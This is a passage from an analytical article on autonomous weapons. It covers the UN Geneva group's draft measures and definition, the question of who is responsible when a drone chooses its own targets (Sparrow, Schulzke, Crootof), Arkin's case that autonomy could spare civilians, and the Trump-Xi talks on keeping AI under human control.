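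- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- make sure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keep it within a set perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The measures use the word "should", and the Red Cross pointed out that they don't specify the size of an area or a length of time. By the final session, the chair had dropped the number of attacks from his suggestions. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the Red Cross asked him to put it back.

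The report the group adopted in September is weaker than the draft in other ways. It still requires human control and judgment to comply with the law. But Human Rights Watch reports that, at the insistence of states including Russia and the United States, it leaves out the references to design and development, ethics, predictability and reliability. The chair had also removed a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, according to another UN transcript.

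### Five attacks with one button

Suppose an operator presses one button and five drones attack the five vehicles on her list. Whether the drones fit the UN's description of an autonomous weapon depends on how the vehicles got on that list.

Before the group adopted the description, the chair explained what it covers, according to a UN transcript. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a class of targets and it works out which objects to attack, the description covers that system. He added that this depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The Pentagon goes by intended use instead, so a drone that could choose targets by itself but always waits for approval is probably autonomous under the group's description and semi-autonomous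 under the Pentagon's definition.

The description covers an operator who orders drones to destroy the first five military trucks they find in a zone, but not one who examines and picks five vehicles herself and uses drones that can attack nothing else. In a case between these two, the software proposes five vehicles and the operator approves the list without looking. Formally, a person determined the targets, but in practice the software did, and the chair's explanation does not cover this case.

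The December measures would not easily rule out this third operator's conduct, because she has limited the attack to five engagements, one type of target and a few minutes. Under the draft, states should mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but there is no minimum standard for how carefully an operator must check a target. The duty of distinction is stricter because it applies to every vehicle. At fifteen seconds each, she needs 75 seconds to check all five.

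Additional Protocol I forbids bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. The rule is about area bombing, and five accurate drones would not break it. But its reasoning also applies to launching five attacks with one button, because correctly identifying four vehicles as lawful targets does not make the fifth one lawful.

### A search without a link

Under the chair's interpretation, the drone that hunts for a launcher by itself is clearly an autonomous weapon, because the commander named a class of target and the drone picks the object. Using it could still be lawful under the December draft, because the word "or" in the measure on deactivation means that the drone does not need a link if it can destroy itself when its time runs out.

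Whether the drone met the draft's requirements would probably depend on the size of the search area. In the earlier example, the drone hit a civilian truck in about 63 per cent of missions when it searched the whole ten-kilometre square, and in about 1 per cent when it searched a single square kilometre. The effects of the wider search would not be limited, although the commander could anticipate them very well. Many military lawyers would probably accept the risk of the narrower search for a valuable target. The draft gives no figure for the cases in between.

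The Red Cross's extra rules would allow this search, because a launcher is military by nature. They would prohibit an autonomous attack on a petrol station like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which could be a military objective only because of how someone uses it.

### Who answers for the machine's choice

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it would be wrong to use weapons that really choose their own targets, because nobody might be fairly responsible for what they did. His argument has four steps:

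1. A just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Without that, an army fails to treat its victims with respect.
2. The programmers are not fairly responsible if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if the weapon learned from experience and did something they could not predict.
3. The commander is not fairly responsible either. The more the machine decides for itself, the less she controls the outcome.
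4. The machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier acts too independently for his officer to control him fully, but is too immature to be fully responsible for what he does.

Most governments reply that the commander remains responsible for the decision to launch. The December draft takes the same position and denies that responsibility can pass to a machine. An officer who releases a dog in a crowd is not excused because the dog chose whom to bite. Similarly, a commander who knows that her drone mistakes one truck in a hundred for a launcher, and sends it over a busy road, has acted wrongly regardless of what it hits. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke argues that blame can also be shared among everyone who shaped the weapon's actions, including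 its developers and the senior officers who set the rules for its use.

This reply works well for the drones now in use. Sparrow had in mind far more capable machines, with something like reasons of their own, while a V2U apparently compares pictures with a preloaded list. The reply is weaker if a drone has a hidden flaw that reasonable tests would not have found. For example, a drone might kill a farmer because his trailer looked like a rocket launcher, even though the developers tested it properly and the commander chose an empty area. Perhaps nobody is to blame in such a case. That also happens with human crews, and US Central Command found no negligence after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. But such deaths could become more common if machines make more of the choices. At Geneva, Panama defended human control partly as a way to establish who is legally responsible.

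Criminal law leaves a further gap because prosecutors at the International Criminal Court generally have to prove intent and knowledge, so a commander who was merely careless might escape conviction. The court's rule on command responsibility applies to crimes by subordinates, and a drone is not a subordinate. Rebecca Crootof, in *War Torts* (2016), proposes that states pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even if no individual committed a crime. Victims could then receive compensation even if Sparrow's question remained unsettled, but this would not satisfy someone who thinks a person must answer for each death.

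### Whether autonomy could spare civilians

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case that robots might eventually behave better in war than people do, though he did not claim they would be perfect. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is surer of the target. It also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property.

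A UN General Assembly resolution recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances", and Russia uses the same argument against new restrictions. The argument deserves attention because hours of human surveillance did not prevent the attack at Uruzgan.

Whether a drone would kill fewer civilians depends on what it replaces. One that recognises rocket launchers may well kill fewer than an artillery barrage across a whole wood, but it may kill more than a pilot who can see the target and turn away at the last moment. Software that cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian also falls far short of the robot Arkin described.

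Autonomous drones could kill fewer civilians per attack but more in total if armies attacked more often because each attack needed fewer people. For example, if the drones killed half as many civilians per attack but an army attacked three times as often, civilian deaths would rise by half.

Some of the advantages Arkin describes also do not require the machine to choose the target. An army could let software cancel an attack that a human has ordered, for instance because a bus has just entered the camera's view, but not start one. A drone with terminal guidance could use such a check after its link fails. The software would sometimes cancel a good attack, but the army would then lose only a drone.

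### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month as the Geneva conference. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in November 2026. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks. Two years earlier, the White House had published a narrower agreement, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

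Even if it were put in writing, Bessent's version would leave most of the Geneva dispute unsettled. A human is involved in a military decision when an operator approves each attack, and also when an officer draws a square on a map and launches a drone that nobody can call back.
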